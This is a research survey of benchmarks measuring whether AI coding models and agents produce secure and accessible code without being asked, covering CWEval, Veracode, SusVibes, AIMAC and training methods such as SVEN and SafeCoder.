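Log injection, the forged log entry described earlier, stayed near the maximum rate in every model family and version. Almost every working program wrote the message to the log with its line breaks intact. HTTP response splitting, a similar mistake, was nearly as common. The program copies line breaks from a visitor's input into the headers that a web server sends before a page, which lets an attacker add headers or replace the page. Only OpenAI's models improved on response splitting. GPT-5 secured more than half of its working programs against it, but its successor lost part of that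 gain.

Removing the line breaks fixes both weaknesses, and any of these models can do it. Santos de Moura and colleagues therefore call the weaknesses a blind spot shared across the field rather than a limit of capability. One would expect this pattern if models copy what most existing code does.

Newer models did improve on other weaknesses. Every family got better at avoiding server-side request forgery, where an attacker makes the server fetch an address the attacker chose. OpenAI's flagship reduced cross-site scripting to zero, while Qwen's models stayed at the maximum.

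Some newer models also reintroduced faults that earlier models had avoided. In one task, a function has to search a text for a pattern, and the caller supplies both. Earlier models wrote code that searched for the pattern as literal text. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated it as a regular expression, a pattern written in a small language for describing text. This makes the search more flexible, but some regular expressions take an extremely long time on certain texts, so an attacker who controls both can tie up the server. OpenAI's newest models also wrote code that read past the end of a block of memory in tasks where GPT-4o's code never did.

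CWEval has only one or two tasks for several of these weaknesses, so a single function can cause a large rise. The researchers inspected samples by hand and found the same construction across models, so the regular-expression finding is not just an accident of scoring. It is still weak evidence of how often such searches come up in ordinary work.

### When the library decides

The same models produced the same weakness at very different rates in different languages. For example, a file in YAML, a text format for settings and data, can contain instructions to create program objects, and a loader that follows them can let whoever wrote the file run code. On the YAML tasks, 80% of working Python programs were vulnerable, compared with none of the working JavaScript programs.

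The JavaScript programs used a loader that is safe by default. Python's usual library, PyYAML, has both safe and unsafe loaders, and the prompt imported an unsafe one. Every program that passed the unsafe loader to `yaml.load` failed. About one program in five ignored it and called `yaml.safe_load`, and all of those passed. The 80% figure therefore partly measures how readily models use whatever the prompt provides.

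The effect appears without a leading prompt in code for signed tokens, which websites use to recognise logged-in users. The server has to check a token's signature and should accept only the signing algorithm it expects. The vulnerability rate was 73% in Go and 71% in C, but 4% in Python. The insecure programs checked the signature with the key but accepted any algorithm in the HMAC family. Python's library requires the programmer to name the algorithm when decoding a token, so nearly every Python program contained `algorithms=["HS256"]`, even those from models that left the restriction out in Go.

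Unpacking archives is the reverse case. Python has a one-line function for it, which the models called without its safety filter. The C and C++ prompts contained an example with no path check, which the models copied. The Go tasks offered neither shortcut, and the models mostly wrote their own check that files stayed inside the folder. They could evidently write the check, but an easier route kept them from doing so in the other languages. This is encouraging for library maintainers, because a safe default removed a fault that had persisted through several generations of models.

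### The dispute over open-weight models

*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, introduced the two measures described above and used CWEval to follow four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Meta's open-weight Llama. With ten attempts per task, the latest versions had gaps of 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. GPT and Claude had improved significantly, while Llama's changes were small enough to be chance. The researchers concluded that open-weight models were stagnating and proprietary ones were improving only marginally.

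From the first version to the last, the gap narrowed by 21.6 points for GPT and 12.9 points for Claude, so the paper understates its results by calling the improvement "marginal". The figure it quotes, about five points, is only the improvement from the first version to the second.

The two studies reach opposite conclusions about open-weight models. In the later study, all five open-weight families narrowed the gap significantly on at least one of the two measures, and DeepSeek did so on both. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, had a gap of 0.28 on a single attempt, close to Llama 4 Scout's 0.296. Santos de Moura and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of families, since one family can't represent all open-weight models.

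Dates probably matter too. Cannavale and colleagues list no Llama version later than January 2025, whereas the newest open-weight models in the other study are all from 2026. They also chose Llama 4 Scout partly because their hardware couldn't run the largest Llama 4 model. However, counting a family as improved if either of two measures moves is lenient, and Moonshot qualifies with a change of 3.7 points. The fairest reading is that the results show no improvement for Llama and clear improvement for DeepSeek. The token-signature check was the only weakness that separated the proprietary models from the open-weight ones among the 32 tested.

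Both studies agree on the overall course of OpenAI's models, on log injection and response splitting, and on the new memory errors.

### Why Veracode's average has barely moved

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, has tested more than 100 models in four rounds and reports almost no progress. The average pass rate was 55% in its first report and 56% in its *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026). The best model in the latest round, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the tasks, down from GPT-5 Mini's 72% a year earlier. The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out that Veracode has an obvious interest in raising the alarm. But its method is public and hasn't changed, so the lack of progress needs an explanation.

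Veracode's 80 tasks cover four weaknesses in four languages, with five tasks for each combination. Each task gives the model one function with part of its body missing and a comment describing what to add. Veracode then runs its own static scanner on the result and checks that the code compiles, but doesn't check that it works.

| Weakness | Average pass rate, all models tested |
|---|---|
| Risky cryptographic algorithm | 87% |
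| SQL injection | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% |
| Log injection | 12% |

The line is flat largely because of which four weaknesses were tested. By late 2024, models had mostly learned to avoid two of them, but they still introduce the other two nearly every time. A model that passes every task for the first two and fails every task for the others scores exactly 50%, and six of the eleven models in the latest round scored between 50% and 53%. CWEval covers 31 weaknesses, including many on which models were still improving, so its overall scores had more room to rise.

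The two series also average different things. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared each model with its own predecessors. Veracode averages whichever models it tests in a given round, so new models can lower the average even while established families improve. Because Veracode doesn't run the code, its score doesn't include gains from turning broken programs into working, secure ones, which account for part of the rise in Google's results on CWEval. Its results also depend on the accuracy of static scanning, an issue that affects every study of this kind.

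A quarter of Veracode's tasks are in Java, which CWEval leaves out. The average pass rate for Java was 30%, compared with 57% to 63% for the other three languages. The tasks cover the same mix of weaknesses in all four languages, so the mix can't explain Java's lower rate. Java is also the only language with a clear upward trend.

Veracode has a different explanation for why cross-site scripting and log injection have persisted. It argues that to prevent them, a model has to trace where a value came from, which a single function doesn't reveal, and it calls this an architectural limitation that more training data won't solve. GPT-5.5's score is hard to reconcile with that. Passing 68% of 80 tasks means passing about 54, and the two easy weaknesses account for only 40 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 14 of the 40 hard ones. OpenAI's flagships also eliminated cross-site scripting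 on CWEval while seeing only one function at a time. A model can learn to escape a value without knowing where it came from, as a programmer can.

Veracode found small differences in its other comparisons. Models that reason before they answer averaged 56%, and the rest averaged 51%. Models with more than 100 billion parameters averaged 53%, and smaller ones averaged 51%. Specialised coding models did no better than general ones.

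Checkmarx, a second company in the same business, paid for a study by Ilya Kabanov of the research firm The Weather Report. Checkmarx's *Capability Without Security* states that Checkmarx initiated the work and that The Weather Report controlled the design and conclusions. According to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, the study tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks. Some tasks came from CyberSecEval, a set of short snippets, and the rest from SusVibes, which uses whole projects. Depending on the model, 83% to 95% of the answers worked, compared with 44% to 61% for older models. But only 24% to 36% of the new models' answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was meant to bring out.

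In several cases Kabanov examined, the model described the right defence in its planning notes but then wrote vulnerable code. Setting the models to reason harder did not improve security, and it halved the number of working solutions.

### Agents in real projects

Developers increasingly hand whole tasks to coding agents, which can read a project, edit its files and run its tests. An agent therefore has more context than a single function provides, so it could write more secure code than the models Veracode tested.

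*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks, each taken from a real Python project whose developers once fixed a vulnerability. The researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature, and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description of what it should do. The project's tests then check whether the feature works, and tests based on those that came with the fix check whether it is secure. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, on 57% of the tasks, but its code both worked and was secure on only 11.8% of them.

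In one of its failures, the agent had to write a password-checking function for Django, a widely used web framework. When an account had no usable password, the agent's function returned immediately, whereas the secure version runs a dummy check that takes about as long as a real one. An attacker could time the responses to learn which usernames exist, a flaw that ordinary tests would not detect.

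Zhao and colleagues also compared two generations of Gemini. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its joint score rose from 6.5% to 12.9%. But on the tasks that all four tested models solved, 21.4% of the newer model's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of the older model's. That comparison covers fewer than 40 tasks for each agent framework, so it is weak evidence of a decline.

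Endor Labs, another security company, runs a public ranking based on SusVibes and has added models since. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results from September:

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 29.7% |
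| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 41.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 42.9% |

GPT-6 Astra's joint score is 14 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in the same agent software, the largest such increase Endor Labs has recorded for OpenAI's models. Writing more working code explains only part of the gain, because the secure share of working patches also rose, from about 30% to 42% (last column). But Anthropic's Opus 5 had already reached 44%, and Fable 5.1 did not improve on that.

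These scores don't quite measure whether models write secure code without being asked, because Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices and Zhao and colleagues' prompts included a general reminder. Endor Labs also removes solutions that an agent recalled from training or found in the project's history. In *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026), Compagna counts 38 such cases for Opus 5, 17 for Fable 5.1 and none for GPT-6 Astra. Scores from different teams are therefore hard to compare. For example, in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), the older GPT-5.4 has a joint score of 28.5% on SusVibes, well above Endor Labs' figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

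*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents with requests that didn't mention security. Its 450 tasks were built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven languages, and agents had to fill in a function, write a file or rebuild a larger part of a project. Six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the highest score for code that was both working and secure was 25.1%, from Claude Fable 5, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 24.7%. The researchers favoured vulnerabilities with large fixes in large projects, so these scores reflect performance on hard cases and can't be used to estimate how much of the agents' everyday code is insecure.

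The agents did best on memory safety, where 34% of attempts succeeded, and almost never prevented information leaks (0.7%) or server-side request forgery (2.4%). Wu and colleagues explain that a bounds check is part of writing a function carefully, whereas specifications don't list which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse. This may also be why models seemed to handle request forgery well on CWEval's short functions, while the agents failed at it here. For most models, C code was the most vulnerable on CWEval, but C had some of the best results here because nearly all of Wu and colleagues' C tasks concern memory safety. Models also did well on memory-safety tasks in CWEval, which scores them separately.

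Agents also wrote insecure code by relying on library defaults. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had to rebuild a Java class that imports YAML files. It read eleven related files, wrote 207 lines and built its own test with 33 checks. The code passed all 14 functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the library's default loader. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader.

Security experts on the team examined 20 failures from each agent and found a different problem in those two models. Both sometimes reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability, and Claude Fable 5 did so most often. In 2021, OpenAI's researchers found that verbatim copying was very rare. Copying may matter more now that models have memorized well-known projects in detail, at least when the task is to rebuild part of one.

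Access to a whole project also exposes an agent to the project's bad examples. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) reports that agents produced working code 2.7 to 7.1 points more often than models that received selected excerpts from the project, but that their security scores differed by no more than 1.3 points either way. The agents named a security concept in only 9% of their searches. They came across the relevant safeguard in about a third of their runs. On tasks where the project contained an insecure example, they came across that example in nearly half.

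Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested how existing code affects the security of the code agents write, as the early Copilot experiment had done by adding a safe or unsafe function to the file. They prepared 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both versions of a pair had the same task, but similar code elsewhere in the project was more secure in one than in the other. All five agents, including those running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the existing code was insecure, by an average of 35.4 points. When three of the agents wrote a new web application beside insecure ones, their joint score was only 3.4 points lower than when there were no other applications, probably because the new application did not have to fit in with the others.

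The researchers then showed the agents their own vulnerable C and C++ code. The agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases when asked to review the code. When asked why they had written it that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its choices isn't reliable evidence by itself, but here the explanations match the results of the paired tasks.

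## Whether models build accessible pages without being asked

Accessibility is easier to test than security in one respect, because one checker can examine any page a model writes, while a security test needs a hostile input designed for each task. Several groups have therefore asked models for ordinary web pages, without mentioning accessibility, and counted the faults.

The largest comparison is AIMAC, the AI Model Accessibility Checker. The non-profit GAAD Foundation launched it in May 2025 with ServiceNow, a software company. In the foundation's *Global Accessibility Awareness Day (GAAD) Foundation Launches AI Accessibility Checker with ServiceNow* (2025), co-founder Joe Devon warns that a few companies may come to dominate AI, and that people with disabilities could lose out if those companies don't prioritize accessibility.

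### How AIMAC scores a page

The AIMAC benchmark has each model write 28 web pages, each for a different kind of site, such as shopping, sports or science. No prompt mentions accessibility. A browser loads each page, and axe-core checks it against WCAG 2.2 at Level AA. *The AI Model Accessibility Checker*, the benchmark's main page, describes two precautions. Because the prompts are public, the software randomizes details such as navigation links to stop companies from training on fixed versions. The benchmark also excludes models that write pages smaller than 10 kilobytes, because a nearly empty page has little in it that can fail.

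The score is called "debt" because lower is better. Critical violations, such as a button without text or a form field without a label, start at 5 points. Serious ones, such as low contrast, start at 2. If a page has *N* violations of the same kind, together they add

$$w\,(1 + k \log_2 N)$$

Here *w* is the starting weight, and *k* is 0.75 for critical violations, 0.5 for serious ones and 0.33 for contrast. The logarithm stops one bad colour in a style sheet from outweighing everything else on the page. A model's overall debt is the median across its 28 pages.

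In AIMAC's *Automotive* results, for example, a page by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro has 16 contrast failures. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, so the debt is 2 × (1 + 0.33 × 4) = 4.64. In the *Business* results, a page by o3, an older OpenAI model, has three critical violations of one kind, for a debt of 5 × (1 + 0.75 × 1.585) = 10.94. A page would need about 12,000 contrast failures to reach that debt on contrast alone.

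The difference in weight is reasonable because a button without a name can stop a blind visitor completely. But it also makes a model's debt a poor measure of how many contrast failures its pages have.

### Results for 37 models, and a later round

In January 2026, AIMAC's table covered 37 models from 12 companies. These are some of the results:

| Rank | Model | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 2.77 |
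| 2 | GPT-5.2 Codex | 3.05 |
| 5 | MiniMax M1 | 3.78 |
| 11 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 19 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.78 |
| 25 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.06 |
| 30 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.18 |
| 37 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10.65 |

OpenAI had five of the ten best models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview came last, with 47 links and 29 form controls that had no name for a screen reader to read aloud. Google could have caught these errors with Lighthouse, its page-testing tool, which includes axe-core.

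The more expensive an Anthropic model was, the worse it did in the test. The small Haiku 4.5 did best, followed by Sonnet 4.5 and then Opus 4.5. Opus produced 810 violations in its 28 pages, compared with an average of 385 for all models.

Low contrast made up 82.8% of all violations and links without text another 10.8%. No other fault exceeded 1.5%. Missing alternative text, which WebAIM finds on more than half of popular home pages, isn't among the six most common faults, possibly because generated pages contain fewer pictures than real ones. But Suh and colleagues also found that GPT-4o did much better on alternative text than the human developers whose pages it rewrote, so models seem to have learned to include it even though much of the web lacks it.

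AIMAC has since tested 42 models, including newer ones from the same companies. The table below shows their debts on four kinds of page, from AIMAC's *Automotive*, *Shopping*, *Gaming* and *Science* results.

| Model | Automotive | Shopping | Gaming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 3.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.64 | 3.85 | 0.00 | 4.51 |
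| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 4.09 | 4.28 | 14.46 | 13.53 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.27 | 5.49 | 7.56 | 5.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.49 | 13.89 | 15.12 | 3.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.63 | 14.24 | 10.87 | 5.27 |
| Average of 42 models | 9.17 | 9.09 | 7.20 | 7.13 |

Each debt figure comes from a single page, so chance plays a large part. For example, GPT-5.4 Pro did worse than the much cheaper GPT-5.4 on two of the four pages. GPT-5.3 Codex had no critical or serious violations on any of the four, and nine models had none on the gaming page. Models can therefore write a page of readable text without being reminded.

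The larger Claude models again did much worse than Haiku on three of the four pages. AIMAC suggests that as models get better at visual design, they face a trade-off between beauty and accessibility. This explanation is plausible, since fashionable designs use pale secondary text and icon-only buttons, but AIMAC hasn't tested it.

### Three-quarters fewer faults than real websites

AIMAC also compares the models' pages with WebAIM's scan of real sites. Models averaged 10.7 violations on a business page, 76.2% fewer than the average of 44.8 errors on real business sites. The difference was 76.9% for technology and computing, 75.4% for shopping, 75.3% for cars, 71.8% for gaming, 70.3% for science and 65.3% for society.

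AIMAC acknowledges that different tools did the counting. Axe-core checked the generated pages and WAVE checked the real ones, and the tools differ in what they look for and how they count it. Real home pages are also large and often the work of many people over several years, while a page written in response to one prompt is probably smaller, with fewer places for a fault.

Suh and colleagues avoided both problems by having models rewrite real pages and running the same checkers on both versions. GPT-4o's average inaccessibility rate was only 16% to 18% lower than the human developers'. Their models were older than AIMAC's, which could explain some of the gap between the two results, but much of the three-quarters difference probably comes from the tools and the size of the pages. Models seem to write somewhat more accessible pages than people, but AIMAC's comparison can't show by how much.

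### Faults that axe-core does not look for

Microsoft's *A11y LLM Eval report* adds stricter tests, and only 12% of its 1,280 samples passed every check. The samples came from eight models, running as agents in GitHub Copilot's software, which each did 32 tasks five times. The tasks ranged from a group of checkboxes to a shopping home page. Microsoft ran axe-core and also wrote tests for each task by hand, such as whether the space bar ticks a checkbox.

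| Model | Samples that passed | Axe-core failures per sample | Hand-written test failures per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 25% | 0.26 | 1.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 0.36 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 0.24 | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14% | 3.56 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 8% | 1.30 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 8.81 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 6% | 1.32 | 2.05 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3% | 3.64 | 2.27 |

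Axe-core found almost no problems in the OpenAI models' pages and far more in the other models' pages. Results on the hand-written tests were much closer, and Opus 4.7 did best. Because AIMAC uses only axe-core, it would miss most of the problems in the OpenAI models' pages here. Haiku 4.5 also came last among Anthropic's models, though it led them in AIMAC's January table.

When a checkbox has helper text beside it, the code should connect the two so that a screen reader reads the text aloud when a user reaches the box. Across three versions of the checkbox task, 115 of 120 samples lacked this connection. About 70% also had no label for the group, so a blind user would hear each option without the question.

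Contrast was again the most common failure that axe-core found, at 89.1% of the total, and it occurred in every model and every task. Microsoft's totals imply that this figure counts each rule once per sample. If so, about 42% of the samples had a contrast failure. The hardest task was a shopping home page with a dark theme, which no model completed without a fault in 40 attempts. In *AI-generated accessibility, an update*, an account of the project's results, Fairchild attributes this to the number of components on the page.

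### Ninety websites built by coding agents

People increasingly build whole websites by describing them to a coding agent and barely looking at the code, a practice known as vibe coding. A fault in such a site may be on a screen that appears only after the visitor fills in a form. Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested such sites from end to end in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*.

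The researchers asked coding agents to build a course catalogue, a meal planner, and a travel journal with charts of the trip's expenses. The prompts described each site's features but not how to build them. The agents were OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, and the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers also varied how much the models reasoned. They collected 90 sites, 30 for each project.

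For each site, the researchers had a separate agent write a scripted user journey. On the meal planner, the script creates a recipe, adds it to the week's plan and ticks items off the shopping list, saving snapshots of the page along the way. The researchers then ran axe-core, IBM's checker and QualWeb on the snapshots and merged the three reports so that each faulty element counted once.

The accessibility score combines how many elements have faults with how many different success criteria the site violates:

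$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{VP + CB}{2}\right)$$

*VP*, the violation prevalence, is the share of interface elements with a fault. *CB*, the criterion breadth, is the number of success criteria the site violates divided by the number the checkers cover. The paper's averages imply that the checkers cover about 40. If 10% of a site's elements have a fault and the site violates 4 of 40 criteria, both terms are 0.10 and the score is 90. The scale is lenient, since a site would still score about 74 if half its elements failed on contrast and it had no other faults.

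The average score was 88.33, with a range from 73.87 to 97.24. None of the 90 sites was free of faults, so even the best would fail WCAG. On average, 80.43 elements had faults, and 62.71 of those failed on contrast. This table shows how many of the 30 sites in each project violated the most commonly broken criteria:

| Success criterion | Catalogue | Meal planner | Travel journal |
|---|---|---|---|
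| 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | 16 | 30 | 12 |
| 1.3.1 Info and Relationships | 15 | 17 | 5 |
| 2.5.3 Label in Name | 17 | 10 | 9 |
| 3.1.1 Language of Page | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1.1 Keyboard | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| 2.5.8 Target Size (Minimum) | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The contrast failures recurred in table headings, navigation tabs, buttons and secondary text. Huq and colleagues suspect that the failures on the meal planners come from a colour setting reused across the whole site. If so, a single edit might fix dozens of elements.

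Most other faults depended on what the site contained. Of the 30 meal planners, which are full of forms, 27 had fields without reliable names or labels, and 25 of the travel journals had defective charts or other graphics. One catalogue had a button that showed the site's title but was named "Go to course catalog" in the code. People who control a computer by voice say the label they see, so this mismatch can leave them unable to press the button.

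Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, and the average functional score was 97.83. The researchers found no association between functional correctness and accessibility, though with so many perfect scores there was little variation to analyze. Someone who ran only the functional tests would have approved those 80 sites, all of which had contrast failures.

Accessibility scores depended on the model. In a comparison of 36 sites, nine for each model, Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85, DeepSeek 90.20, Qwen 89.19 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance. Neither the agent nor the reasoning effort made a significant difference, though the comparisons were too small to rule out a modest effect from either. Claude Code averaged 88.94, Codex 88.88 and OpenCode 89.94, while high effort averaged 89.47 and low effort 88.06. Among three sites built with the same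 agent, model and settings, the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of 6.60 points.

The agents' logs help explain the faults. In an average run, the agent took 79 actions and spent 38 of them verifying its work, but no agent ran an accessibility check. The model mentioned accessibility in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning, usually when discussing names for controls, page structure, alternative text, keyboard access or visible focus. Contrast, the one criterion that every site failed, was not among these main subjects.

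*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a partial explanation. Many models work only with text and never render the page, so they can miss faults that appear only on screen. They also get little feedback on interface quality during training. But an agent can find low contrast without seeing the page, because the W3C formula uses only two colour values and a coding agent could write a script for it in a few seconds.

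### Why OpenAI's models came first in two tests and last in another

OpenAI's models took the top three places in both AIMAC's January table and Microsoft's test, but GPT-5.6 Sol came last of four in the study by Huq and colleagues. In AIMAC, models build single pages, while Huq and colleagues had agents build whole sites. Microsoft also ran its models as agents, so agent use alone doesn't explain the reversal.

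Differences in scoring explain part of this. On AIMAC, a page with 5 contrast failures has a debt of 3.53 and one with 63 has a debt of 5.94, so repeating a bad colour dozens of times adds little to a model's debt. The score for whole sites counts every additional faulty element in full. But Microsoft's raw axe-core counts also count every repeated fault in full, and OpenAI's models still had by far the fewest faults.

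The remaining differences between the tests are the size of the task and the versions of the models. A site with forms, calendars and charts has more kinds of elements than a single page, and a model that is good at one may not be good at the other. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than any OpenAI model in the other two tests, and it was compared with Sonnet 5 rather than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. OpenAI's newer model may have got worse, Anthropic's may have got better, or both. Chance may also have contributed, because each model's average comes from only nine sites. Running GPT-5.5 on the same three projects would help to separate these explanations.

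### Accessibility and security compared

In both accessibility and security, every model shares at least one fault. All 90 websites had low-contrast text, and nearly every working program in the CWEval study let a visitor forge log entries (log injection). The models made the logging mistake much more consistently. A logging function handles line breaks in one place, and models almost always get it wrong. A website has hundreds of pieces of text, and a single low-contrast one fails the site, even though the models mostly chose readable colours. In the 24 of 90 sites for which Huq and colleagues report the figure, only about one element in eight failed on contrast. A closer parallel to log injection is the failure to connect checkboxes to their helper text, which occurred in 115 of 120 samples.

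Complete products have high failure rates partly because they have many places to go wrong. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications, 182 of which (91%) had at least one vulnerability. Larger applications had more vulnerabilities in total but fewer per thousand lines of code (0.22 in the largest group, 0.85 in the smallest). WebAIM found a similar pattern in home pages.

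Escaping a line break in a log entry and choosing a darker grey for a caption are small, well-known fixes that any of these models can make. But a darker caption changes how the page looks, and some people will prefer the paler version, so training models on people's preferences between designs could push them towards low contrast. Nobody sees the difference when a logging function escapes a line break, so training on preferences between logging functions wouldn't encourage log injection in the same way, though it might not discourage it either.

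Functional tests miss both accessibility and security faults, and models can produce these faults even when they mention the issue. Models mentioned accessibility in nearly half the readable runs, but the sites from those runs averaged 89.73, barely above the overall average of 88.61. The Checkmarx study found the same gap between plans and code in security.

Some newer models have also done worse than older ones, in both accessibility and security. According to AIMAC, Gemini 3 Pro Preview produced less accessible pages than Gemini 2.5, and on CWEval some newer flagship models had security faults that earlier models had avoided. The accessibility evidence is weaker because AIMAC doesn't give a score for the older Gemini Pro model alongside the new one.

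The biggest difference from security research is that no accessibility study appears to have followed successive versions of the same models on the same tasks, as the CWEval study did for security. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (Aljedaani and Mollik, 2026) reviewed 33 peer-reviewed studies published up to November 2025. Only one presented a benchmark, and evaluation methods varied widely.

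The limited evidence on successive versions is mixed. AIMAC tests the latest version of each model line and drops the previous one. When GPT-5.2 Codex replaced GPT-5.1 Codex in January, the debt fell from 3.53 to 3.05, and GPT-5.3 Codex had no debt on the four later pages shown above. That looks like steady progress, at least on the problems axe-core can detect.

Microsoft's results don't show the same progress. GPT-5.2 passed 41% of an earlier version of Microsoft's test, while GPT-5.5 passed 18% of the current one. Fairchild warns against comparing the two directly, because the prompts changed and the checks became stricter. The models also now run as agents rather than answering a single prompt. On the current test, GPT-5.4 passed 15%, and its gap with GPT-5.5 is about five samples in 160, which could easily be chance. Fairchild concludes that "newer does not mean more accessible", and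 he thinks models inherit inaccessible patterns from the open web however capable they are. The first claim fits his data, but a single round of tests can't show that more capable models will still inherit those patterns.

Accessibility researchers have measured how accessible people's own pages are, and there is some evidence that models' pages are more accessible. There is little evidence on whether models are improving. In security, several model families have clearly improved, but no large survey of human code shows whether they now write more secure code than the programmers they learned from.

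## The case for training the standard into the model

Someone who has never heard of WCAG won't mention it in a prompt or run an accessibility checker on the result. A beginner who asks for a login routine won't mention log injection either. Training can help these people because it changes the default output. AIMAC aims for models to write accessible code by default.

A company that builds a coding product can add a hidden reminder to every request or run a checker on every answer, and its users don't have to know about either. But trained behaviour stays with the model wherever it is used. The same model usually runs in many companies' products, and anyone can download an open-weight model and use it without a reminder or checker.

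These standards are also unusually easy to train on. Developers can teach a model the contrast rule using the W3C formula, without the human judges they need to teach it to write well. A short script can label any number of colour pairs as passing or failing, and can score every page the model writes. AIMAC says its whole automated test is "easy to lint and produce synthetic data for" (linting means checking code against rules automatically), and describes a perfect score as the least a developer should achieve. Log injection is nearly as easy to train against, since an automated test can catch it too.

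Models can also already write the fixes, as earlier experiments showed, so training only has to make them do so more often. On this view, developers could add a checker's result to the functional tests they already use as a reward.

### Learning from labelled and repaired code

The idea of training on a checker's verdicts goes back at least to 2023. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tried it on PEP 8, the style guide for Python, which covers matters such as spacing and line length. They used an automatic style checker to label code in the training data as good or bad, put the label in front of the code, and trained a small model from scratch on the result. With *c* as the label, the loss was the usual one with an extra condition:

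$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The model learns what both kinds of code look like, and the user or the software starts the text with the "good" label to get the good kind. Unlike filtering, this lets the model learn other things from the faulty code. The researchers ran the same experiment on offensive language and on leaked personal details. Across the three experiments, labelling cut unwanted output by up to a factor of ten and worked better than ordinary initial training followed by fine-tuning. The code experiment used PEP 8, a Python style guide that has little to do with security or accessibility, but a checker could label a corpus for colour contrast in the same way.

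Labelling a corpus for security is harder because scanners make mistakes, so researchers turned to code that programmers had repaired. He and Vechev (2023), in *Large Language Models for Code*, introduced SVEN, a method that learns from programs before and after a security fix. In one pair, a function turns stored text into part of a web page, and the repaired version first neutralises any script hidden in the text. He and Vechev checked existing datasets by hand to remove changes unrelated to security, which left about 1,600 programs. A dataset with about 19 times as many pairs, assembled without this manual check, gave worse results.

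SVEN doesn't change the model's own parameters. It learns two "prefixes", one for secure code and one for insecure code. A prefix is a sequence of numbers that the software loads into the model's internal state before the model reads the request, so it works like a prompt that doesn't have to consist of words. It's tiny, at about 0.1% of the model's size. Training uses three losses:

- On the lines that the fix changed, one loss raises the probability of the secure version under the secure prefix, and of the insecure version under the insecure prefix.
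- On the same lines, a contrastive loss pushes the two prefixes apart, so that each favours its own version over the other.
- On the unchanged lines, a third loss penalises any departure from the original model's predictions, to preserve its ability to write working code.

With the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model, the secure prefix raised the share of secure programs from 59.1% to 92.3%, and the insecure prefix lowered it to 36.8%. Scores on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, hardly changed.

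He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, added security training to the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. Their method, SafeCoder, automatically collects pairs of vulnerable and fixed code. It searches hundreds of millions of code changes on GitHub for words that suggest a security fix, then runs CodeQL on the project before and after each matching change. If CodeQL finds a vulnerability before the change and none after, SafeCoder adds the pair to the dataset, and GPT-4 writes an instruction that either version would satisfy.

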